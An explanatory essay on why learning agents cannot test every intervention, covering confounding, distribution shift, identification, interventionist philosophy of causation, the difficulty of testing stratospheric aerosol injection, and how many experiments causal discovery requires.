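# Why learning agents cannot test every intervention and must generalise from incomplete data

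## Observing, intervening and generalising

Causal inference is the study of how to find out what causes what and how to predict the effects of acting on a system. The field goes back to the statistics of the 1920s and the American biologist Sewall Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), and it now draws on computer science, economics, epidemiology and philosophy. It matters to any agent that learns and acts, because a sensible choice between two actions depends on what each would cause. A learner can get evidence about these effects by watching, which is easy but can mislead, or by trying actions out, which is more dependable. No learner can try everything, so it has to predict the results of some actions from the results of others.

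### Sun, shorts and ice cream

Suppose a man wears either shorts or trousers each day and sometimes buys an ice cream. Three variables describe each day: Z is 1 if the day is sunny and 0 if it is dull, X is 1 if he wears shorts and 0 if he wears trousers, and Y is 1 if he buys an ice cream and 0 if he doesn't. Half the days are sunny. He wears shorts on 80% of sunny days and 10% of dull ones. Whatever he wears, he buys an ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of dull ones.

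That description is already a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on its direct causes. One can use the model to calculate the results of actions. Researchers usually draw such a model as arrows from causes to effects. Here one arrow runs from the sun to the shorts and another from the sun to the ice cream. Drawing no arrow between shorts and ice cream asserts that neither affects the other.

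Two thousand days of this man's life would look, on average, like this:

| Kind of day | Days | Days with ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, shorts | 800 | 720 |
| Sunny, trousers | 200 | 180 |
| Dull, shorts | 100 | 25 |
| Dull, trousers | 900 | 225 |

A learner might have a record of the clothes and the purchases but not of the weather. Its data are observational, meaning that they record a system the learner did not manipulate. It counts ice cream purchases on 745 of the 900 days with shorts, about 83%, and on 405 of the 1,100 days with trousers, about 37%. We write this as P(Y | X = 1) ≈ 83% and P(Y | X = 0) ≈ 37%, where P(Y | X = 1) is the probability of an ice cream purchase on a day when the learner sees shorts. The two probabilities differ by 46 percentage points, even though wearing shorts has no effect on anyone's appetite in this example.

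The difference comes from the weather. Of the 900 days with shorts, 800 are sunny, so shorts are good evidence of sun. An ice cream seller in a windowless kitchen who hears that the man has come out in shorts should therefore expect a sale. But the seller can't use this correlation to predict the effect of handing out shorts, because doing so would not change the weather.

### What changes when somebody acts

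An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a value from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. The man intervenes on X if he tosses a coin each morning and wears shorts on heads, but not if he looks out of the window and dresses for the weather. Randomised trials use the same idea. A coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the usual influences, such as education and insurance, no longer affect who takes it.

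The coin yields interventional data, records of what happened after an intervention. In two thousand days of coin-tossing he wears shorts on about 500 sunny days and 500 dull ones. He buys ice cream on 450 of the sunny days and 125 of the dull ones, which makes 575 out of 1,000. The days with trousers come out exactly the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps this result apart from the earlier one. P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the probability of an ice cream when something outside the system has put the man in shorts, and in this example

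P(Y | do(X = 1)) = P(Y | do(X = 0)) = 57.5%.

Written out in full, the observational and interventional probabilities differ in one place only. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set the two calculations side by side for a model of this kind:

- Seeing shorts: P(Y | X = 1) = Σ P(Z = z | X = 1) × P(Y | X = 1, Z = z) = 0.89 × 90% + 0.11 × 25% ≈ 83%
- Putting on shorts: P(Y | do(X = 1)) = Σ P(Z = z) × P(Y | X = 1, Z = z) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 25% = 57.5%

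Both sums run over the two kinds of weather and use the same chance of an ice cream in each. They differ only in the weight given to each kind of weather, because seeing someone in shorts is evidence about the weather, whereas choosing to put shorts on is not.

The sun here is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, say that confounding is present whenever P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y | do(X = x)). It is harder to say exactly which variables are confounders. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, examined six candidate definitions. Epidemiologists had traditionally looked for a variable that correlates with both the exposure and the outcome, but controlling for such a variable can create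 bias. This can happen when the variable has two hidden causes, one of which also affects the exposure and the other the outcome. Holding the variable fixed makes those two causes correlate, which in turn biases the comparison between exposure and outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser concluded that a confounder is, roughly, a member of some minimal set of variables whose control removes the confounding. The sun meets this definition because splitting the days by weather removes all of the spurious difference.

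Confounding can also make a helpful action look harmful. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a model in which people with worse headaches take more aspirin and also have longer headaches. The average length of a headache therefore rises with the dose, even though aspirin shortens each person's headache.

An agent that mistakes a correlation for an effect can make a bad decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Cheryl, whose occasional potassium deficiency both makes her eat bananas and gives her migraines. She gets a migraine on about 65% of the days she eats a banana and 12% of the days she doesn't. If she thinks the bananas cause the difference, she will give them up. But the probability of a migraine is 26% whether she makes herself eat a banana or makes herself abstain, so she would lose a food she likes without making migraines less likely.

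### The same man in a duller climate

Suppose he keeps all his habits but moves somewhere with sun on only 10% of days. Of 2,000 days there, he wears shorts on 340 and buys ice cream on 189 of those, about 56%. The learner's old figure of 83% is now far too high. The interventional probability also changes, to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 25% = 31.5%, and is still the same for shorts and trousers.

This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model learned and those in which it is used. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, classifies such shifts by whether the change is in the inputs (covariate shift), the outcomes (label shift) or the relation between them (concept shift). *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that these shifts tend to occur together when a hidden common cause changes.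 In the move north, all three occur. Days with shorts fall from 45% to 17%, days with ice cream from 57.5% to 31.5%, and the chance of an ice cream given shorts from 83% to 56%.

On a sunny day he still wears shorts 80% of the time and buys ice cream 90% of the time, and his rates for dull days are also unchanged. A learner that had recorded the weather could reuse those rates in the north and would need only the new share of sunny days. Without the weather, it could not estimate them. Reddy and colleagues make the general point that when the confounder is hidden, the stable relationship is missing from the observed data. They found that other variables that carry information about the confounder can help make up for this, even when those variables have no effect on the outcome.

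*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that interventions also produce distribution shifts. If the learner concludes from the 83% rate that wearing shorts causes ice cream purchases, and persuades the man to wear them every day, the rate on days with shorts drops to 57.5% in the original climate. Acting on the prediction made it inaccurate, which is one reason to ask what happens when AI systems trained on recorded data begin to act.

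The learner could have found this out in advance by putting him in shorts at random for a few weeks. It can't run the same experiment with the sun, because it can record Z but not set it.

### Three gaps between the data and the answer

A learner faces three separate problems in predicting what its actions will do, and it is easy to mistake progress on one for progress on another.

**From a sample to the whole population.** Any record is finite, and a short one may be unrepresentative. After 100 days the learner has seen about 45 days with shorts, and its estimate of P(Y | X = 1) carries a standard error of between five and six percentage points. After 10,000 days the error is about half a point. Statistical learning theory extends this to predictors of any kind. Let R be a predictor's error rate on future cases and R_emp its error rate on the m cases it learned from. With probability at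 least 1 − δ, in the version that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give,

R ≤ R_emp + √[ (h (ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m ].

Here h measures how flexible the class of predictors is. It is the largest number of points that predictors in the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is 3, and at 95% confidence the square root is about 16 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 2 with 100,000. More data therefore shrinks this gap predictably, provided that the cases are independent and future ones come from the same distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" if these conditions fail.

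**From observation to intervention.** The learner's estimate converges on 83%, the value of P(Y | X = 1). With ten million days of data on clothes and purchases, the learner would know this value to several decimal places but would still be wrong about P(Y | do(X = 1)) by 25 percentage points. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans split inference into a step from the observations to their probability distribution and a further step from that distribution to the equations that describe how people behave. He called the difficulty of the second step the identification problem. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that gathering more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, which requires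 either stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

Both remedies work on the shorts example. Tossing the coin supplies a different kind of data. Alternatively, the learner can record the weather too, compare shorts with trousers separately on sunny and dull days, and average the results using the overall share of each kind of day. This gives 57.5% without changing what the man wears, but the figure is right only if the sun is the sole common cause of the shorts and the ice cream, and the shorts don't affect the sun. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses the same three-variable case and observes that if the model also allows an arrow from X (the shorts) to Y (the ice cream), its assumptions have no testable implications in the data, so the learner has to get them from elsewhere.

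Researchers disagree about whether causal reasoning needs a special language. Pearl holds that it does, while the statistician Andrew Gelman has called the causal apparatus a needless complication. Mlodozeniec and colleagues favour ordinary probability. They write down one joint model of the world as observed and the world after the intervention, specify which parts the two share, and calculate from that. For aspirin, the shared parts are how severe headaches are to begin with and how the body responds to a given dose. The do-notation is then a convenient shorthand for such a model. This seems right about the notation, but it doesn't close the gap between observing and intervening. Mlodozeniec and colleagues themselves say that causal questions require significant modelling assumptions, and one of these is that the body responds in the same way in both worlds.

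**From tested to untested interventions.** A learner that runs experiments learns the effects of only the interventions it has tried. Suppose it can also put a hat on the man, and it tries shorts alone, a hat alone, and neither. Those trials don't determine what he will buy in shorts and a hat, because the two garments together might have an effect that neither has alone. Repeating the same three trials wouldn't help. In *Intervention Generalization*, Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023) describe a laboratory that has knocked out several genes and wants to predict the effect of a new combination of knockouts. They write that if no experiment applied more than one intervention at a time, it is unclear why an off-the-shelf statistical model should be informative about pairs. The model will still produce a prediction, but it may depend more on the model's built-in biases than on the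 experiments. Predicting the result of an untried intervention from the results of others is called intervention generalisation, and it always needs some assumption about how the interventions combine.

The learner could at least run the missing trial with the hat, but it cannot intervene on the sun. Suppose it has perfect records of weather, clothes and purchases, and has finished its trials with shorts. In the model above, sunshine makes the man want ice cream. Another theory is that high summer brings both the sunshine and the ice cream van, and that sunshine itself does not make him want ice cream. With suitable numbers, both theories fit every record and every trial with shorts. But if something blocked the sun without changing the season, he would buy ice cream on 25% of days under the first theory and would still buy it on 57.5% under the second.

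## Interventions that cannot be carried out

To decide between the two theories about the ice cream, somebody would have to block the sunlight over the man's town without changing the season, which nobody can do. Many other interventions cannot be carried out either. The reasons matter to a learner, because money or a better tool will remove some of these obstacles but not others.

### What stands in the way

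Some causes are too big, too distant or too far in the past for anyone to change. Nobody can alter the moon's pull on the oceans to see what happens to the tides. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward adds that even a civilisation able to move the moon might not be able to isolate its effect on the tides. If it used another massive object to move the moon, that object would also pull on the oceans.

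Other systems are within reach, but there is only one of each. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. Economists can't do the same when a central bank raises interest rates and inflation falls, because they can't observe the same country with rates unchanged. They can compare the country with its past or with its neighbours, but oil prices were different then and the neighbours have different banks. The effects of changing the climate are even harder to isolate, because there is no similar planet to compare with Earth.

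Other trials would take too long or cost too much. A trial of whether diet in infancy affects dementia at eighty would not finish within its designers' lifetimes. Cost is highest for rare effects. Suppose a drug doubles the yearly risk of a disease that strikes one person in 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, a one-year trial needs about 2.35 million people on the drug and as many off it. At $1,000 a person, the trial would cost $4.7 billion.

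Some trials would be easy to run but are unethical. Researchers could learn a great deal about the effects of smoking by randomly assigning fourteen-year-olds to smoke for forty years, but no ethics committee would approve the trial.

The last obstacle is the least obvious: there may be no action that changes the intended variable and nothing else. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, work through the example of total cholesterol. In their simplified model it is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and a person's heart disease score averages 2 × LDL − HDL. There are many ways to raise the total by one unit:

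| Action | Change in total cholesterol | Change in disease score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | +1 | +2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Raise each by ½ | +1 | +½ |

Raising total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart, because the effect depends on which types of cholesterol rise. Any diet or drug that raises the total also changes the mixture of types in some particular way, so even a bigger budget would not let researchers test the total alone.

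### Causes that nobody can change

Many scientists explain causation in terms of manipulation: X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. This definition suits people who run experiments, but it's less clear what it means to say that the moon's pull causes the tides when nobody can change that pull.

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They then had to explain how friction between continental plates could have caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They answered that the plates resemble the artificial models that seismologists can manipulate. Woodward objects that a small model can leave out processes that become important only at full size. To know that the model resembles the plates in the right respects, one must already know that the same causes operate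 in both.

Woodward's own account does without the agent. An intervention on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, is any event that meets four conditions:

- It alone determines the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
- It does not affect Y except through X. Paying the man to wear shorts fails here, because he can spend the money on ice cream.
- Nothing that affects Y by some other route also causes the intervention. Choosing clothes by the weather fails here.
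- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

A coin toss or a natural event without human involvement can meet these conditions. Woodward also allows physically impossible events, as long as a well-founded theory lets us work out what would follow if they happened. A change in the moon's distance easily meets this requirement. The moon's tide-raising force falls with the cube of its distance, so a moon twice as far away would raise the tides with an eighth of the force. Physicists already reason this way when they calculate the effect of an instantaneous push.

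A causal claim is unclear if nobody can say what it would mean to intervene on the cause. For example, nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a lizard, so "being a raven makes it black" is at best an unclear causal claim, and one about pigment genes would be better. Pearl thinks any model of the whole universe has the same problem, writing that "causality disappears because interventions disappear" when nothing is left outside the model to intervene.

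The main objections concern interventions that are merely possible. In 2003 Woodward wrote that X directly causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y while one holds the other variables fixed, and by "possible" he meant logically or conceptually possible. In *Interventionism*, Alexandre Marcellesi applies this definition to contraceptive pills and epilepsy. The pills do not cause epilepsy, but a world in which they did would involve no contradiction. Some possible intervention on pill-taking therefore changes who has epilepsy, and the definition wrongly counts the pills as a cause. Marcellesi argues that requiring interventions to be physically possible doesn't fix this. Considering only the possible worlds most similar to ours might fix it, but that brings in the laws of nature, and he sees little reason to use interventions once one has the laws.

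Alexander Reutlinger raises a related dilemma for Woodward's theory. If we can say what a causal claim means without mentioning merely possible interventions, then the theory is just another theory about what would have happened if X had been different. If we can't, Reutlinger argues, these far-fetched interventions lead to wrong conclusions about what would have happened.

The best reply to Marcellesi depends on the difference between "could" and "would". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward reads a causal claim as covering every intervention that sets X to the given value in the circumstances the model is meant for. One strange world where the pills cause epilepsy is then irrelevant. Marcellesi maintains that rewording the definition with "would" doesn't save it. He would be right if the strange worlds still counted, but they don't if the circumstances include the way our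 own world works. As he says, this makes the account depend on laws, but that is acceptable for Woodward because he never promised to define causes in non-causal terms.

One possible reply to Reutlinger is that the idea of an intervention settles what to hold fixed. Suppose the barometer had read low this morning. There would probably have been a storm if it read low because the air pressure was low, but not if somebody had pushed the needle down. Only the second case bears on whether barometers cause storms. Interventions also show which way causation runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credit Christopher Hitchcock with the observation that one can solve the equation linking the moon to the tides either way round. Plugging in different tides and calculating a different pull would seem to show that the tides cause the moon's pull. Thinking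 about interventions avoids this mistake, because holding back the tide with a dam would leave the moon's pull as it was.

These replies seem good enough for a learner that wants to act, if not for a philosopher who hopes to explain causation in other terms. But they don't explain how to find out which causal claims are true. Nancy Cartwright has accused interventionists of confusing a claim with one method of testing it, and Woodward answers that they can accept other methods. People can confirm a causal claim from observational data alone, as astronomers did with their theories of the sun, but the claim is still about what would happen under an intervention. Both theories of the ice cream predict what would happen if the sunlight were blocked on a summer's day, and at least one of them is wrong, even if no one ever finds out which.

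### Matching an action to a model

Even when a learner can act, it still has to decide which intervention in its model the action corresponds to. Jørgensen and colleagues introduce this problem with an invented conversation. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will go on varying around zero as before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A now equals 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well and should try again. Eventually he finds an action that makes B equal 5 and leaves A alone, and Sofia says she was right.

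Sofia's prediction that intervening on B would not change A could not have failed, because she counted an action as an intervention on B only if it left A unchanged. If B had caused A, she would have rejected every action that showed it.

Her rule is the one most people would give. An action counts as a certain intervention if it gives the chosen variable the right values, leaves the rule for every other variable unchanged, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets this standard exactly when its results match the model's predictions. Every model that fits the observational data therefore survives every experiment. They go on to prove that no rule, except this circular one, meets all of these reasonable-sounding requirements:

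- An action that behaves exactly like an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

So experiments can refute a model only if we give something up. One option is to drop the second requirement and assume that each action changes the rule for only one variable. In the cholesterol example, the records show the disease score rising by half a unit for each unit of total cholesterol, and a naive model treats that as the effect of raising cholesterol. An action that raises LDL by one unit raises the score by two, so the naive model is wrong. Under the circular rule, its defender could keep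 the model by saying that the action had also intervened on heart disease.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that brings about the change. Someone asking what a week of smoking would do to their heart isn't asking about smoking while also taking up running. But which action is simplest depends on how one measures simplicity. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person choosing among six spots, three on the left and three on the right, where two of the three on the left give a reward. A model built from random choices gives "go left" a two-thirds chance of reward. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left-hand spot at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest one, which never gives a reward.

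In a drug trial, an agreed protocol settles in advance most questions about which action counts as which intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that any similar agreement exists for the variables that machine-learning systems construct from raw data such as pixels. For these variables, the match between an action and an intervention is another assumption, which the learner can get wrong even if its model is correct.

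### Cooling the Earth with stratospheric particles

One serious proposal for reducing sunlight is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulfur dioxide high in the atmosphere to form sulfate particles that reflect some sunlight into space. Volcanoes sometimes do the same. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C in 1992 and warmed again as the particles fell out. The Asian monsoon weakened sharply that summer, and the ozone layer thinned.

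The Pinatubo eruption comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, since the climate did not cause it. It is strong evidence that sulfate in the stratosphere quickly cools the Earth. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a sulfate layer maintained for decades, because the cloud was gone before the climate could respond fully.

Comparing a volcanic eruption with a permanent programme of dimming sunlight is most misleading for rainfall. Land cools faster than the sea, and the temperature contrast between them influences the monsoon, so a brief dimming disturbs the rains more per degree of cooling than a lasting one. *Can we test geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011) found in a climate model that the change in Indian rainfall per degree of global cooling could be about seven times larger when sunlight rose and fell every two years than under a slow, sustained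 change. A forecast for a permanent programme based directly on the summer of 1992, the year after Pinatubo erupted, would probably overestimate drought.

A deliberate test could last longer than an eruption. But in 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three co-authors argued that nobody could test the climate's response without, in effect, carrying out the whole scheme. They gave two reasons why starting small and watching for trouble would not work.

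A permanent programme to cool the Earth with sulfur would keep adding it to air that already contained a cloud of particles. Theory suggests that these particles would then grow larger than those from volcanoes. Larger particles cool the Earth less, so the programme would need more sulfur. Researchers cannot test this with a small release into clean air, and a cloud big enough for the test would not stay in one place.

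The other reason is that weather and climate vary so much on their own that a small effect is lost in the noise. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 each released between 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, and no one could measure a climate response to either. Robock and his colleagues thought that a detectable signal would take about 5 million tonnes a year, equivalent to a Pinatubo eruption every four years, for about a decade. In simulations, that amount reduced summer monsoon rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect the food and water of more than two billion people. Releasing the sulfur only over the Arctic weakened the same monsoons, because the cooling spread south. Stopping the experiment suddenly would also be unsafe, because when modellers switched the injections off, the temperature rose much faster than if they had never begun.

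MacMynowski and colleagues accepted many of these points but doubted that a test had to be full-scale. They ran twelve 500-year simulations in which sunlight strengthened and weakened on a regular cycle. Switching a test on and off gives the single Earth a kind of control group, because one can compare the on years with the off years and look for changes that keep time with the switching. The relative error in the estimated response is then

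σ = 1 / (s × u × √N),

where N is the length of the test in years, u is its strength in watts per square metre, and s says how clearly the effect stands out from natural variation. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 3.7 watts per square metre. In their model s is 0.83 for global temperature and 0.27 for rainfall over India. A test at one watt per square metre would therefore pin down the effect on global temperature to within about a quarter after 20 years, and the effect on Indian rainfall to within about a half after 50. Halving the strength of the test quadruples the time.

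A rough limit could be set sooner. A decade of dimming at 0.4 watts per square metre would be enough to establish, with 90% confidence, that the temperature response to a dimming that offset doubled carbon dioxide was no more than 1.5°C above the estimate. That bound is loose, given that the model's figure for doubled carbon dioxide is 2.2°C. Local effects are much harder to measure. Over most of the planet, detecting any change in local temperature would take more than 50 years of dimming at one watt per square metre.

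This answers the argument from noise, at least for global temperature. It does not address the argument about particles, because the simulations dimmed the sun directly and contained no sulfate. No short test would reveal slow changes, such as those in ocean circulation. A programme that dims sunlight over the whole planet for 20 years is also a large experiment, and MacMynowski and colleagues themselves say that one could accurately call it "sub-scale deployment". The two groups are closer than they first appear on regional rainfall, which matters most to the people living there.

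*The Truth About Geoengineering* (Victor, Morgan and colleagues, 2013) said it was time to begin small field tests to understand how such schemes would work in practice. The research still consists of models, laboratory work and existing observations, according to *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026). Models' estimates of how much cooling a given injection would produce differ by roughly a factor of two, and about 40% of the disagreement comes from how the particles form and grow. To study this, Gruener proposes outdoor releases totalling about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide, one two-millionth of what Pinatubo emitted. These would be far too small to affect the climate at the surface, so they would be safe in that respect but couldn't show how the climate would respond.

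Part of the resistance to solar geoengineering is political, and hundreds of researchers have signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of research on it. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, and Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Despite these divisions, the start-up Stardust has raised $75 million for reflective particles and wants governments as customers, as Young reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, warns that governance is lagging behind what states and companies are doing. Measurement is also a problem, and Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that engineered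 particles could help to build the measuring tools that any decision would require.

The organisation Reflective has set out the most detailed plan, with a checkpoint before each of the last two phases at which the work could stop. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* gives these estimates:

| Phase | Question | Time | Cost | Cut in uncertainty about cooling per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What does existing evidence show? | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | no estimate |
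| 1 | Do particles form and grow as models predict? | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | about 25% |
| 2 | Do they spread around the globe as predicted? | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | about 66% |
| 3 | Does the climate respond as predicted? | ongoing | not yet known | no estimate |

Because some of the work can run in parallel, Gruener estimates that it would take at least ten years and $370 million to reach a well-informed decision about starting phase 3. The first three phases might show that the idea is bad, which Gruener would count as a success. If they don't, governments would have to use evidence from models, volcanoes and particle measurements to decide whether to begin cooling the planet, because the predicted effects on the climate could be checked only as the cooling begins in phase 3.

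## How many experiments complete testing would take

If a learner could set every variable it cares about, quickly and safely, the number of experiments it needed would still depend on what it wanted to know. Finding the causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, can take surprisingly few experiments. Filling in a full table of outcomes, with a row for every combination of interventions, can take more than anyone could ever run. It is easy to quote the smaller number as if it applied to both.

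### Finding the arrows

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first presented in 2005) gives the number of experiments it takes to find every causal arrow among N variables. In each experiment, the experimenter chooses some of the variables, sets each one independently at random, and observes the rest.

If an experimenter randomises one variable, X, and observes another, Y, the pair gets a directional test. If Y varies with X no matter which other variables are held fixed, X is a direct cause of Y. Otherwise, either Y directly causes X or neither directly causes the other, and the test can't distinguish these cases because randomising X stops any other variable from affecting it. If the experimenter randomises neither variable, the pair gets an adjacency test. A correlation that remains no matter which other variables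 are held fixed then shows that one of the pair directly causes the other, but not which one is the cause. Randomising both gives no information about the pair.

Two tests therefore settle any pair: either a directional test and an adjacency test, or directional tests in both directions.

With eight variables, A to H, an experimenter can randomise A to G one at a time. Each pair among these seven gets a directional test both ways. The experimenter never randomises H, but each pair that includes H gets a directional test when the other variable is randomised and an adjacency test in the other six experiments. Seven experiments are therefore enough. Six may not be, because without G's experiment, G and H would have no directional test. In general, N variables take N − 1 experiments, so 20 variables take 19.

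This is a worst case, and a lucky experimenter can finish sooner. *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013) gives the example of a chain in which Z affects Y and Y affects X. An experimenter who starts by randomising Z discovers the whole chain in one experiment, while one who starts with X needs a second experiment.

Randomising many variables together saves far more. The trick is to split the variables into halves, then split both halves at the same time, and so on:

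| Experiment | Randomise | Watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | C, D, G, H |
| 3 | A, C, E, G | B, D, F, H |
| 4 | nothing | everything |

For every pair of variables, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one variable but not the other, which gives the pair a directional test. Most pairs also get their second test in these experiments. B and C, for example, get opposite directional tests in experiments 2 and 3. Only the pairs containing A do not, because the experimenter randomises A in all three experiments, which rules out both an adjacency test and a directional test towards A. Experiment 4 supplies the missing adjacency tests.

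Nobody can do it in three. Two variables that the experimenter always randomises together and always watches together never get a directional test, so each variable needs its own pattern of randomising and watching. Three experiments allow only eight patterns, and eight variables use them all, including the pattern with no watching. With seven variables one can leave that pattern out, and three experiments suffice. Eberhardt and colleagues show that the number is always log₂ N, rounded down, plus one:

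| Variables | One randomised at a time | Any number randomised together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 19 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

Equipment may limit how many variables an experimenter can randomise together. If the limit is two, eight variables (A to H) take five experiments. The experimenter first randomises A with B, C with D, and E with F, then splits these pairs by randomising A with C and E with G.

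### Hidden causes, feedback and cost

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects two of the N variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that nothing has filtered which cases get into the data. They also assume that the experimenter learns exactly which variables are independent of which in every experiment, and that these independences match the graph. Choo and Shiragur (2023) explain in *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* that this requires being able to collect as many samples as desired. It also requires that effects do not cancel out, as they would if a drug raised blood pressure by one route and lowered it equally by another. Choo and Shiragur warn that real data can violate this no-cancellation condition, especially when samples are small.

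Hidden causes make the adjacency test unreliable, because a lasting correlation between X and Y might come from an unmeasured variable. It is safer to test every pair in both directions, which means randomising every variable at least once. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N experiments would then be enough if each randomised one variable, and 2 log₂ N if each could randomise several. In *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, Hou, Park and Li (2026) have since proved that N single-variable experiments are enough, and that some systems need all N, when the data may also be filtered, for example by measuring only the cells that survived. These experiments produce a summary graph, in which some arrows may reflect the filter and not a causal effect.

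One extra experiment is a small addition, and joint randomisation also adds few experiments if every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The halving scheme no longer works, because the experimenter randomises D only in experiment 1, when B is also randomised, and so never tests whether D affects B. Hyttinen and colleagues fix this by randomising each variable in a different set of experiments, with all the sets the same size. Five experiments contain ten different pairs, enough for eight variables, and six contain 20 different triples, enough for 20 variables. This design also works when there is feedback between variables.

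Without the assumption of weighted sums, systems with both feedback and hidden causes can take many more experiments to test. Warming thaws permafrost, for example, which releases greenhouse gases and causes more warming, while other environmental factors may affect both the warming and the thaw. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, prove that finding all the direct causes of one variable can require an experiment that randomises every one of them while leaving that variable alone. If even one other cause is not randomised, its links can produce the same pattern of independences as a direct arrow would, even when that arrow is missing. In the worst case, randomising variables together therefore no longer reduces the number of experiments, and 20 variables take about 20 experiments, nearly all of which randomise 19 variables at once.

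Dropping the assumption about cancelling effects also makes testing more demanding. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) gives one method that may have to randomise N − 1 variables together. Another method in the paper uses smaller interventions, but the number of experiments grows with N², and the interventions must still be large enough to block every indirect route between two variables.

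The series with the fewest experiments may not be the cheapest either. For eight variables, the halving scheme involves 12 randomisations and the one-at-a-time scheme only seven, so an experimenter who pays for each randomisation would prefer the longer series. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) allows for hidden causes and a different price for each variable. Its method uses the expensive variables in as few experiments as possible. Given enough experiments, it finds which variables affect which, directly or indirectly, for at most twice the lowest possible cost. Finding the cheapest design is NP-hard even without hidden causes, so a fast general method for it would also solve many other hard problems quickly.

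Addanki and colleagues also show that every design of this kind must include an intervention on each variable. A learner that can't rule out hidden causes therefore can't complete the graph if one variable, such as the sun, is beyond its control.

### Filling in the table

Even a finished graph leaves most questions about combinations open. Eberhardt and colleagues define an arrow from X to Y to mean that Y varies with X for *some* values of the other variables, without specifying which values or how large the effect is. Suppose two switches each have an arrow to a bell. The bell might ring when both are on, when at least one is on, or when exactly one is on, and these are only three of the ten rules that fit the two arrows.

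With 20 on/off switches there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, where a setting is one complete choice of values for everything the experimenter can control. Trying one a minute without stopping would take two years. Real interventions come in more than two versions. Suppose each of 20 drugs can be absent, or given at a low or high dose in the morning or the evening. Each drug then has five options, and there are 5²⁰ settings, about 95 trillion, which would take three million years to try at one a second. Repeating them for ten age groups and both sexes multiplies the number of experiments by 20. Order may matter too, and there are 2.4 billion billion orders in which to give 20 drugs. If a dose can vary continuously, the number of settings is infinite.

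A learner that assumes nothing about the rule needs to try every setting. Suppose the bell rings only when all 20 switches are on. A learner could try the other 1,048,575 settings, 99.9999% of the total, and never hear it. Its records would fit equally well with a bell that never rings, and no analysis of them could favour one rule over the other without some further assumption.

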